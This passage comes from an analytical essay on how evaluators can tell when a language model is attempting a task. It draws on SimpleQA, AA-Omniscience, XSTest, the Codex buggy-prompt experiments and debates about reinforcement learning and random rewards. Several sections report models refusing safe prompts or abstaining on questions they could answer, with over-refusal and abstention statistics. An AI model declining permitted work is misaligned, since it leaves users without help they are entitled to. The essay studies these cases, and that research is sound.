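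The evaluator has to decide what a near miss looks like for each task, which is fairly easy for multiplication and hard for legal advice. This approach also fails for the very weakest models, whose answers may have nothing to do with the size of the numbers being multiplied. Their outputs look random rather than like attempts, just as flapping your arms in front of a door doesn't look like an attempt to open it. If the evaluator discards every output, no failures are left and the conditional is trivially satisfied. The protocol therefore needs a minimum share of outputs that must count as attempts before it can support a claim of ability. Harding and Sharadin's warning points to this requirement, but they do not set a figure.

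Another reply is to report the inconsistency instead of discarding it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates tasks that a model can no longer do from tasks that it does only some of the time. A model's ceiling is the share of tasks it solves on at least one run, and its floor is the share it solves on every run. In the paper's made-up example, a model has four runs at each of ten tasks. If it solves nine tasks on some runs but none on all four, its ceiling is 90% and its floor is 0. If it solves six tasks every time and the other four never, both are 60%. Over four runs, the model that multiplies correctly with probability 0.7 would have a ceiling of about 99% and a floor of about 24%, which describes it far better than a score of 100%. But this method counts every run as an attempt, so it does not identify refusals or textbook continuations. With enough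 runs, even UNIFORM's ceiling would rise.

The objection therefore rules out a test that requires identical outputs, but not the definition the test is based on. For weak models, evaluators need a test they can use to identify bad attempts, and they should report how many outputs they discarded.

### Interpretationism about a model's goals

Harding and Sharadin describe their condition as a step towards a view of trying like the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. Dennett argued that we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. He called the last method the intentional stance. We use it on a chess program when we say that the program wants to protect its queen. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that the stance suits language models too, since knowing about graphics cards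 and network layers hardly helps anyone write a good prompt.

Interpretationism goes beyond the claim that it is useful to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to a system. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system actually has these attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the attitudes are patterns in behaviour as a whole, so they need no particular internal state, and they do not require consciousness or much intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald are interested in models that invent a name for a new thing and then refer to it. Interpretationists can explain this by saying that the model intends to refer.

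If interpretationism is true, directedness is closer to real trying than Harding and Sharadin need to claim. Whether the model was aiming at the sum would depend only on whether that aim explained its behaviour well. However, interpretationists look at much more behaviour than one answer and a few variations on it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting its goals. They found that behaviour in games suggested beliefs and desires, but they did not think the evidence decisive. The later journal version also covers models such as Claude and Gemini, and still treats stability as the main question. A model might easily be directed at adding whenever someone asks for a sum without having any goal stable enough to satisfy Goldstein and Levinstein.

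DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that language models can plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaningful speech requires. If these critics are right, a model that outputs 57 may not be trying to add.

This would matter little to Harding and Sharadin, who say that nothing depends on whether directedness deserves the name "trying". Chalmers similarly says, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that a system has a "quasi-desire" if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing a desire, whether or not it has a real one. An evaluator can use quasi-desires to predict when a model will succeed at multiplication. So the case for directedness does not depend on interpretationism, though interpretationism would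 strengthen it.

### How directedness does on the five tests

Directedness is often easy to detect. An evaluator needs only to send the model several variations of each question, which takes many runs but no access to the weights. Detection is harder for translation and other tasks where few changes to the input are irrelevant.

The definition does well on independence because an output can be directed at a sum and still be wrong. A test that requires identical outputs does worse because, when errors are scattered, an output that passes is more likely to be right. Allowing near misses reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

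Directedness is strongest on specificity. One well-chosen pair of numbers can expose even the model that multiplies when asked to add. It remains uncertain whether the evaluator has considered the right alternatives, and whether two tasks with the same outputs are different tasks.

The test of subject is less clear. In Harding and Sharadin's definition, the network that produces the directed output also has the ability. But the prompt, which they count as a background condition, helps to determine what the output is directed at. Chalmers thinks we talk to something tied to a particular conversation and its memory, rather than to the network or the hardware. Dung and Thormann (2026) cite Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, among others, on whether a model's states belong to a running copy of it, to a conversation or to some related entity. An evaluator can say that the network has the ability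 and the conversation has the aim, but with people we expect the same individual to have both.

Checking for directedness usually rules out outputs that are not attempts. If a model asked to multiply 347 by 86 replies "The working is left to the reader", the reply stays the same when 347 becomes 348, so it is not an attempt at the product. Most refusals stay the same too. But a model might reply "I can't multiply 347 by 86 for you", which changes with the numbers and could well stay the same if the request were reworded. It would then meet both conditions of the behavioural test for multiplication. To exclude it, the evaluator has to recognise that declining the request explains the output better than attempting the multiplication does.

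## Acceptance, refusal and abstention: evidence from tests that count attempts

An evaluator can recognize the reply "I can't multiply 347 by 86 for you" as a refusal without testing variations of the question. This suggests a simpler analogue of trying than directedness. On this proposal, an attempt begins when the model accepts the instruction instead of declining it, and any answer it then gives is part of the attempt, however bad.

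The proposal accounts well for scattered errors, which the behavioural test tends to discard. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It output 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. If attempting means not declining, these are three failed attempts, and they are good evidence that the model could not recall the date.

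### Counting attempts

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a test that counts attempts. It has 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, such as which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer, in this case Wout Weghorst, and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Virgil van Dijk" counts as incorrect, and both "I don't know the answer to that question" and a suggestion to look it up online count as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves and disagreed with the grader about two.

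If a model gets c questions right and i wrong, and does not attempt n, its attempt rate is (c + i) / (c + i + n). Its success rate on attempted questions is c / (c + i). Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all questions it gets right.

The table below gives SimpleQA results for four models. Wei and colleagues tested two of them in 2024, and the results for the two later models come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues. The last column gives the share of attempts that were correct.

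| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Success given attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 36% | 35% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The two later models get almost the same number of answers right, but o4-mini attempts nearly every question and gpt-5-thinking-mini attempts fewer than half. Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing largely to the way developers score models. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with a probability q of being right gains q − k(1 − q) points on average by answering, so answering scores better than declining when q is greater than k / (1 + k). Most benchmarks set k at 0, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. If k is 1, guessing raises it only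 when the guess is more likely than not to be right, and if k is 9, only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

Developers can therefore move the attempt rate up or down without teaching a model anything about the questions. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to mark their refusals with special tokens, and found that switching these tokens off lowered refusal rates by up to about 5 or 10%, depending on the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for outputting "I don't know". Changing the size of the reward changed the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

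*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a harder test than SimpleQA, sets k at 1, so its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, which models answer without tools. The grader also allows for partly correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. Among the first 36 models tested, the lowest attempt rates were 42% and 65%. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

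The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra must therefore have declined, or answered only in part, far more of the questions it did not get right. A model can also get a very low rate by hardly ever answering. In September 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

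### The selection problem

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 40 right. Model B answers only 50 and gets 35 right. Success given attempt is 40% for A and 70% for B, even though A gives more right answers. B may be more capable than A, or it may have answered only the questions that were easy for it.

To apply the conditional analysis, we need to know how B would do if it tried all 100 questions. Let a be its attempt rate, s its success rate on the questions it attempts, and u the share of the declined questions that it would have got right. Its success rate on the whole test would be a·s + (1 − a)u. For B this is 0.35 + 0.5u, which ranges from 35% if it would have got every declined question wrong to 85% if it would have got them all right. B would match A if it got just 5 of its 50 declined questions right. The evaluator can measure a and s from the test, but not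 u.

The two models could even have the same knowledge. Perhaps A also got 35 right among the 50 questions that B answered, then guessed at the other 50 and got five right by luck. In that case, the gap between 40% and 70% would exist only because B declines more readily.

Something similar happens with real models. Jackson and colleagues reported 39% accuracy for GPT-5 at high effort and 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Their hallucination rates were 81% and 26%, so wrong answers made up about 49% and 22% of the test. Leaving partly correct answers aside, success given attempt was about 44% for GPT-5 and 42% for Haiku. An evaluator who looked only at success given attempt would think the models about equally knowledgeable, although GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers.

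In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon was right more often when it attempted an answer. Fable's main score was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon had the highest main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Success given attempt was therefore about 76% for Fable and 93% for Carbon. Carbon would have matched Fable's accuracy if it had attempted the questions it skipped and got about a quarter of them right.

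Models with equal accuracy can also differ in how often they attempt an answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and other entities, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama gave wrong descriptions 30% of the time and Gemma almost 59%, because Llama declined far more often. The paper warns that some models decline too often to be useful, and reports abstention rates of about 56% for GPT-oss-20B and 49% for Claude Sonnet 4.

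An evaluator can estimate u by requiring an answer to every question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested models with and without permission to abstain. Its training method gave full reward for an expression of uncertainty as well as for a right answer. Before this training, Qwen3-8B rarely abstained on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and got 22.3% of its attempts right. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions and got 40.2% of its attempts right. Its success given attempt almost doubled, but it gave fewer right answers overall, because 40.2% of the 44.8% it attempted is only about 18% of the whole test.

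Harding and Sharadin's protocol allows changes to the background conditions, and requiring an answer is one such change. This method is more useful for abstentions than for refusals, because a model that declines for safety reasons may still decline when the prompt requires an answer. If it does, u remains unknown and the evaluator should report a range.

Whether a failed attempt matters depends on what the model is used for. Artificial Analysis (2025) wants models to decline factual questions they cannot answer, but notes that in coding an attempt that might not work can still be useful. An attempt rate that suits a programmer may therefore be far too high for a reference librarian.

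### Why models decline

The reasons a model gives for declining suggest different values of u. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected refusals from public post-training datasets and labelled more than 8,600 of them using 16 categories. Their "should not" group covers requests that are illegal, invade someone's privacy or conflict with the developer's standing instructions. Their "cannot" group covers requests that need a skill or information the model lacks, or an output it cannot produce, such as an image.

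Some of the "cannot" categories concern the question rather than the model's abilities. If a user asks for help with a faulty program but forgets to include it, no programmer could fix it. Questions with an invalid premise are similar. AbstentionBench, a test from Meta, includes many such cases. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) lists five of its scenarios: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the matter is subjective, the context is incomplete, or the user's intent is unclear. Declining in these cases is little evidence of what the model could do with a properly stated question.

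Von Recum and colleagues could not make the categories exclusive. A request for an explicit picture may break a content rule and also go to a model that can't draw. A model that answers "I can't make that picture" could have either reason or both, so an evaluator who assigns the answer to one category may be wrong about what the model would do if the other obstacle were removed.

Researchers who study excessive refusal must also decide what counts as declining. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Its annotators counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, regardless of accuracy or relevance. They counted a response as a full refusal if it offered only an alternative, such as decorating a piñata when the user had asked about smashing one, and as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing and complying. *Beyond Over-Refusal*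 (2025) keeps these three labels while extending XSTest to 580 prompts of 12 types and adding longer conversations.

Other recent papers that use XSTest have only two labels. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) asked its grader to choose between refusal and compliance, and told it to count a polite explanation that redirects the user as a refusal. By this measure, a model trained on a fixed refusal message declined 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76% of the unsafe ones. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) counted a response as a refusal only if it explicitly stated an unwillingness or inability to do the task. Any response that addressed the query, even a humorous or digressive one, was not a refusal. The suggestion to decorate the piñata would probably count as an answer under this rule. The same outputs can therefore have different attempt rates under different grading instructions, and a difference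 between two papers may reflect only those instructions.

### What "I can't" shows about ability

We usually believe a person who says "I can't swim", because she knows what happened when she was in water. A language model can output "I can't do long multiplication" for reasons unrelated to how it has performed on such problems. The datasets that von Recum and colleagues studied contain responses written by people or by other language models. Training on these responses makes a model more likely to refuse the kinds of request refused in the examples, whether or not it could do the task. Von Recum and colleagues describe a model that declines a calculation because it knows it lacks the mathematical ability, but their annotators were classifying texts and did not need to check whether any model had that ability.

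The word "can't" is also ambiguous. XSTest describes a full refusal as a statement that the model cannot answer, "in the sense of will not". People use the word this way too, as when a shop assistant who could make a sale but won't tells a child "I can't sell you that". In refusals of this kind, "can't" is not evidence of inability.

"I don't know" can be more informative, depending on how the model came to use it. The PopQA figures allow a rough estimate of how often Qwen3-8B would have been right on the questions it declined after training. The share of right answers fell from about 22% to 18%. If the original model answered every question and the training changed only which questions it declined, it lost about 4 right answers per 100 questions by declining 55. It would then have got about 8% of the declined questions right, compared with 40% of those it still answered. An "I don't know"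 from this model is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that it would fail.

Such an estimate does not carry over to another model, because a model that received a larger reward for abstaining might decline many questions it could answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether "I can't" is true has to find out what happens when the model does not decline, for instance by rewording the request, requiring an answer or changing the standing instructions. She then relies on the model's performance and uses the statement only to decide what to test.

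### Hard cases

Acceptance and performance diverge in several ways. In the clearest case, a model replies "Sure, I'll multiply those for you" and then stops. It has explicitly accepted the request without doing any of the multiplication.

A model may also accept a request and then answer something easier. Asked for 347 × 86, it might output "a bit under 30,000", which is true but only an estimate. If the reference answer to a question about citations is 120,000, SimpleQA's grader treats "around 100k" as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Jackson and colleagues would count an accurate answer at the wrong level of detail as partly correct, and so as a kind of attempt.

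Under SimpleQA's rule, whether a response counts as an attempt can depend, oddly, on the reference answer. The grading instructions discuss a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children. One response states that the names can't be given without a web search, but adds that he has two children. It is graded as not attempted. Another states that the names are unknown, but adds that he has three children. It is graded as incorrect, and therefore counts as an attempt. Both responses give a number instead of the names, and they differ mainly in whether the number is right.

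Another version of the grading instructions, in *Cortex* (2026), counts an incomplete answer as incorrect and an answer too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. A response that names one of the daughters and is unsure of the other counts as not attempted under SimpleQA's instructions, but might well count as incorrect under the *Cortex* version.

A model can start a task and then stop. It might correctly write that 347 × 80 is 27,760 and then output "I'm unable to finish this". SimpleQA's definition would classify this as "not attempted", since the output neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it, but by ordinary standards the model had begun to multiply. As with the Everest climber, an evaluator has to decide how far the model must get for its output to count as an attempt, and has to do so before counting. The decision matters more for tasks with many steps.

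In the reverse case, a model disclaims and then complies. "I'm not sure, but I think it's 29,842" is an attempt on any reasonable view, and SimpleQA's grader would mark it correct. A response can also disclaim one question and attempt another. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist, where the right response is to abstain. Of the 64 abstentions its researchers read by hand, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or invented. A count of abstentions would include these 11 as cautious responses, though each was also a failed attempt to inform the user about something else.

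Questions about non-existent things also raise the problem of impossible tasks. If a model describes the side effects of a drug that does not exist, it has accepted a task at which it could not succeed. It may still have made an attempt, as Holguín and Lederman's geometry teacher did. The failure shows that the model did not detect the false premise, but shows nothing about its knowledge of real drugs. Detecting the false premise is a different task, and perhaps the one the evaluator cares about.

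In such tests, a model may succeed by declining to answer. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) removed the right option from half of its 2,900 multiple-choice questions, so that "I don't know/None of the above" became the correct choice. Artificial Analysis has since taken multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general test, and added an option to decline. The ordinary AA-Omniscience prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting ignorance is "better" than getting the wrong answer. The instruction is therefore to answer or else admit to not knowing, so a model that abstains has fully accepted the request without attempting the question.

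### Onset, necessary condition or sign

These cases count against treating acceptance as the start of an attempt. A model can output "Sure, I'll multiply those for you" and then make no attempt. It can also make an attempt before the user sees it accept or decline. For example, it might work out the product in its reasoning tokens, reach 29,842, and then output a refusal because its standing instructions forbid doing pupils' homework. Anyone who read the reasoning would say that the model had multiplied the numbers and withheld the result.

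An explicit statement of acceptance is clearly not necessary for an attempt, because most attempts consist only of an answer, such as "29,842". If giving an answer also counts as accepting, acceptance might still be necessary. But to recognize "29,842" as an answer to the multiplication and not, say, a page number, the evaluator has to ask what the output is aimed at, so acceptance in this sense presupposes directedness and cannot replace it.

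One could instead define acceptance as an internal state that precedes the model's output. Interpretability researchers have looked for internal correlates of refusal, and a state of acceptance could in principle exist without any words of acceptance. But with only outputs as evidence, acceptance is best treated as a sign of an attempt. This sign is useful because a plain refusal usually means the model didn't attempt the question, and an evaluator can easily spot plain refusals in thousands of responses.

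### Acceptance and the five tests

Acceptance does best on the test of absence. Every grading scheme with a "not attempted" label treats some failures as non-attempts, and rates as high as 52% show that the distinction matters in practice. The label also covers some outputs that don't decline the task. SimpleQA's grader would presumably put "The working is left to the reader" in the same class as "I don't know", since neither contains the product or contradicts it. This may not matter for a claim about ability, but an evaluator who reads the class as a count of refusals would be mistaken.

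Attempts are also fairly easy to detect. Wei and colleagues found two disagreements in 300, which suggests that a language model can apply a clear rule consistently. But they tested only one rule, and other researchers have written different ones. A grader also cannot tell an honest "I don't know" from one that conceals an answer.

Whether an attempt can be identified independently of its success depends on the definition of an attempt. Jackson and colleagues' grader treats a response as not attempted only when it gives no answer, which someone could judge without knowing the right answer. SimpleQA's grader requires the reference answer, and in the example about Obama's children it counts a wrong response as an attempt but not a similar true one. Even under Jackson and colleagues' better definition, models that abstain well do so mostly on questions they would get wrong. This doesn't violate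 independence, but it makes the success rate on attempted questions overstate success on the whole test.

Acceptance is weak evidence of which task a model is attempting. "Sure" fits any request, and a model can agree to multiply two numbers and then add them instead. XSTest can count irrelevant answers as compliance because it measures only willingness. A capability evaluation that did the same would treat an error in the model's addition as evidence that it multiplies badly.

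The test of subject is hard to apply in practice because the system that accepts or declines a request may include more than the model. A company's standing instructions can make a network refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. Artificial Analysis also lists Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that a second model responds to some requests in place of the first. If so, the attempt rate for that entry describes the whole product, and some of the attempts and successes belong to the second model.

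## Base models: experiments on attempting a task or continuing a document

Models learn to accept or decline requests mostly in post-training, which a base model has not had. If an evaluator gives a base model the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it may output another quiz question, such as "What is the capital of New Zealand?" It may also output "Sydney", a mistake many people make online, or the correct answer, "Canberra".

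All three can be good predictions. Suppose that in documents containing this question, another question comes next 50% of the time, "Canberra" 40% and "Sydney" 10%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match these percentages. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model would therefore output "Sydney" on about one run in ten, even if it always got the capital right when continuing an encyclopedia article. The evaluator needs some reason to think the model was attempting the question before counting "Sydney" as a failed attempt.

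### Codex and buggy code

An early experiment on this problem used Codex, which OpenAI made by training a language model further on public code, still by next-token prediction. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) argues that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue its prompt than as "trying" to help the user (the quotation marks are the paper's). If this description is right, Codex should follow confused code with confused code, even when it can write something better.

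The researchers tested Codex on 158 short programming problems, each with a description of the function to write and tests to check it. Before each problem they put three other problems with solutions. In one condition the solutions were correct, and in another each had a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

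The paper defines capability and misalignment in a way that lets us say Codex could have done better without crediting it with intentions. A model is capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, by training it a little further, or by using another technique that draws out abilities the model already has rather than adding new ones. A model is also capable of a task if it can do a second task that requires the first. It is misaligned with its user if it outputs B when she would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where she wants A from situations where she wants B.

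This definition doesn't need an analogue of trying, but it does need a way to tell whether a technique draws out an ability or adds one. Researchers still disagree about which of these reinforcement learning does. The paper also doesn't test its assumption that a little training would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code.

The experiment resembles Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test. A correct function is the same whatever the quality of the earlier solutions, so a model aiming at correct code should ignore that quality. Codex's output changed with it, which suggests that an aim of matching the examples explains the bugs better.

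Another explanation is that buggy prompts confuse the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* considers this unlikely because the training data contained plenty of poor code. The results in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) make it more plausible. That study placed the bug inside the function that the model had to finish, and the success rates of four smaller models fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. The models did better, at 3.9–9.3%, when they had to write the whole function from scratch. The paper conjectures that the models overlook small changes in code, or cannot work around a bug because such workarounds are rare in good code, either of which would be an inability.

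But the bugs in the Codex prompts were all in other functions, so Codex had nothing to work around. Larger models are also presumably better at detecting bugs, so if confusion were the cause, the gap should probably have shrunk with size. Matching the examples remains the better explanation for Codex. Developers have since trained coding models on whether their programs pass tests, which should weaken the tendency to match buggy examples, so the result is mainly evidence about models without that training.

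### One worked example

If a base model fails because it is continuing the wrong kind of document, a small change to the prompt should help a lot. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a large gain from such a change for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model Alibaba built for mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 51.0% to 75.4% when the prompt included one worked example.

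One example can show where a solution begins and ends, but it can hardly teach the mathematics of 500 other problems. Showing where a solution ends matters because about 20% of this model's responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can prevent a grader from finding a final answer. The paper allows that an example may also improve the reasoning. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post about the same model, reports that a "spurious" prompt gave a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 over the developer's default prompt.

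An example in the prompt may therefore make the model attempt problems more often, succeed more often when it attempts them, or both. If it mostly increases attempts, the model could already solve many of the problems it was failing. The same ambiguity affects the larger dispute about what reinforcement learning does.

### More ability or more frequent use

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in solutions that passed. This method has produced much of the recent improvement in mathematics and coding. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often.

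Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same prompts without worked examples. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* runs. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent run, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each run therefore has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 runs.

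The trained models did better on a single run, but the base models overtook them as the number of runs, *k*, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 runs than its trained version did. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of runs, while the trained version solves each of six on 90% of runs and never solves the other four. On a single run, the trained version would solve 54% of the problems on average, compared with 5% for the base model. Over 128 runs, the base model would solve nearly all ten, while the trained version would still solve only six.

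With that many runs, some right answers will be lucky. Answers in AIME, an American school math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had correctly answered 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used correct reasoning. The same was true of 5 of 6 problems on AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on these problems, although the AIME sample is tiny.

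Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models more efficient at finding solutions without giving them new ways of reasoning. Their evidence about base models comes from mathematics, because their coding and visual comparisons started with models that had already been post-trained. They also report that base models often gave unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt included no examples.

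Pass@k counts every run, including those in which the model never attempts the problem. If a base model attempts a problem on 10% of runs and succeeds on half of those attempts, its success rate is 5%. The rate is also 5% if it attempts the problem on every run and succeeds on one run in twenty. Both cases produce the same pass@k curve, but training that only raised the attempt rate would make the model much better only in the first case.

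Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) that training raises success itself. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5). If the probability for each step rises to 0.7, it solves the whole problem about 17% of the time. To test this, they trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. The probability of getting all the separate steps right predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

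Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, a limit based on finding no successes in 128 runs. By this standard, training gave the models new abilities. But a model that succeeds on 0.2% of runs has about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once in 128, so Yue and colleagues could describe the same change as more frequent use of an existing ability. Under either description, the model gets better at problems it attempts, and a higher attempt rate would not produce that improvement.

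### The first word and the later choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separate the start of a solution from the rest. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained with reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, training raised accuracy on a single run from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained version nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", whereas the base model often began computing at once or continued the template that marks turns in a chat.

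When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and let it write everything else, its accuracy rose to 13.2%. That increase was 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so it presumably works by making a different kind of text more probable. They also had the base model write while the trained version chose the token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy was then 18.4%, compared with 14.7% when they used the base model's most probable token at those positions after the same opening.

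The later choices therefore contributed more than the opening, and it mattered which tokens they were. In one AIME problem, the base model found two families of solutions but missed that they overlapped, whereas the combined system checked for the overlap and got the answer right. Zhang and colleagues note that Lin and others had earlier found that alignment training also changed only a few tokens.

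Their figures also allow a rough check on how much of the gain could come from attempting more problems. Under ordinary sampling, 12.2% of AIME responses had no final answer. If all of these were non-attempts, the base model would still have succeeded in only about 11% of its attempts, far below the trained version's 19%. A final answer is a crude sign of an attempt, since a model can guess or state one after losing track of the problem. Even so, most of this model's failures look like wrong answers, not continuations of some other document, and reinforcement learning seems to have improved the attempts.

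### Rewards at random

Random rewards should separate the two explanations more clearly, because they carry no information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained on rewards for correct answers. Since random rewards did nearly as well, the model may already have had the ability and only needed to use it.

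Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, the training algorithm's limit on each update. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model was already likely to do. This model often reasons by writing code without running it, and the share of its responses that contained such code rose from 65% to over 90% with training. The same training often failed to help models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families.

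Memorisation is a rival explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had evidently seen many of the problems before, and training with random rewards may have made it more likely to recite their answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly made problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the effect in particular layers and describes it as a switch to memorised answers. However, its tests assume that any question the model went from getting wrong to getting right during training had leaked, which is part of what they need to show.

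A recited answer would fail Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, so it is weak evidence of an attempt at the problem. But memorisation may not explain every gain. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can also help in uncontaminated settings. They attribute this to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

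A simpler possibility is that the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracy reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official and standardised results for the same models. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting examples in the prompt, which requires no training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, one example in the prompt raised the score by 24.4 points, slightly more than random rewards did, though the two experiments may have started from different scores.

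*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) depends less on old benchmarks because it used synthetic arithmetic problems. The experiments used copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its base training. Late in that training, its developers had switched from a broad mix of mostly web text to selected data that included task-focused material. Random rewards did little for copies saved before the switch, but could produce large gains in copies saved soon after it.

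In their most informative experiment, they trained one of the later copies on random rewards and replaced the arithmetic problems with strings of random tokens. In one condition, the prompt still began with an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the prompt contained only random tokens. The copy started at 20.5% accuracy on real problems. With the instruction, the best of 32 training runs ended at 68.5%, although the model saw no real problems during training. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%.

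The best run shows a larger effect than is typical. In a related experiment where the highest score was 80%, the average gain was only 4.5 points. Still, memorised answers cannot easily explain the difference between the two conditions, since neither contained a question. The difference suggests that a task instruction can bring out in a base model a way of responding that random training sometimes makes more common.

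### Sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get similar gains without further training. Their method raises the base model's probability for each whole text to a power α and rescales, which favours texts that were already probable. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose one opening of a solution leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to two texts with probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks the second opening about 84% of the time, because its total probability of 0.6 is larger than 0.4. Power sampling with α = 4 picks the first about 61% of the time, because the most probable single text begins that way.

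Nobody can compute this exactly for long texts, so the algorithm approximates it. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, lets the model rewrite everything after that point, and tends to keep the new version if it is more probable than the old. Karan and Du report that this nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and sometimes beat it on coding and other tasks.

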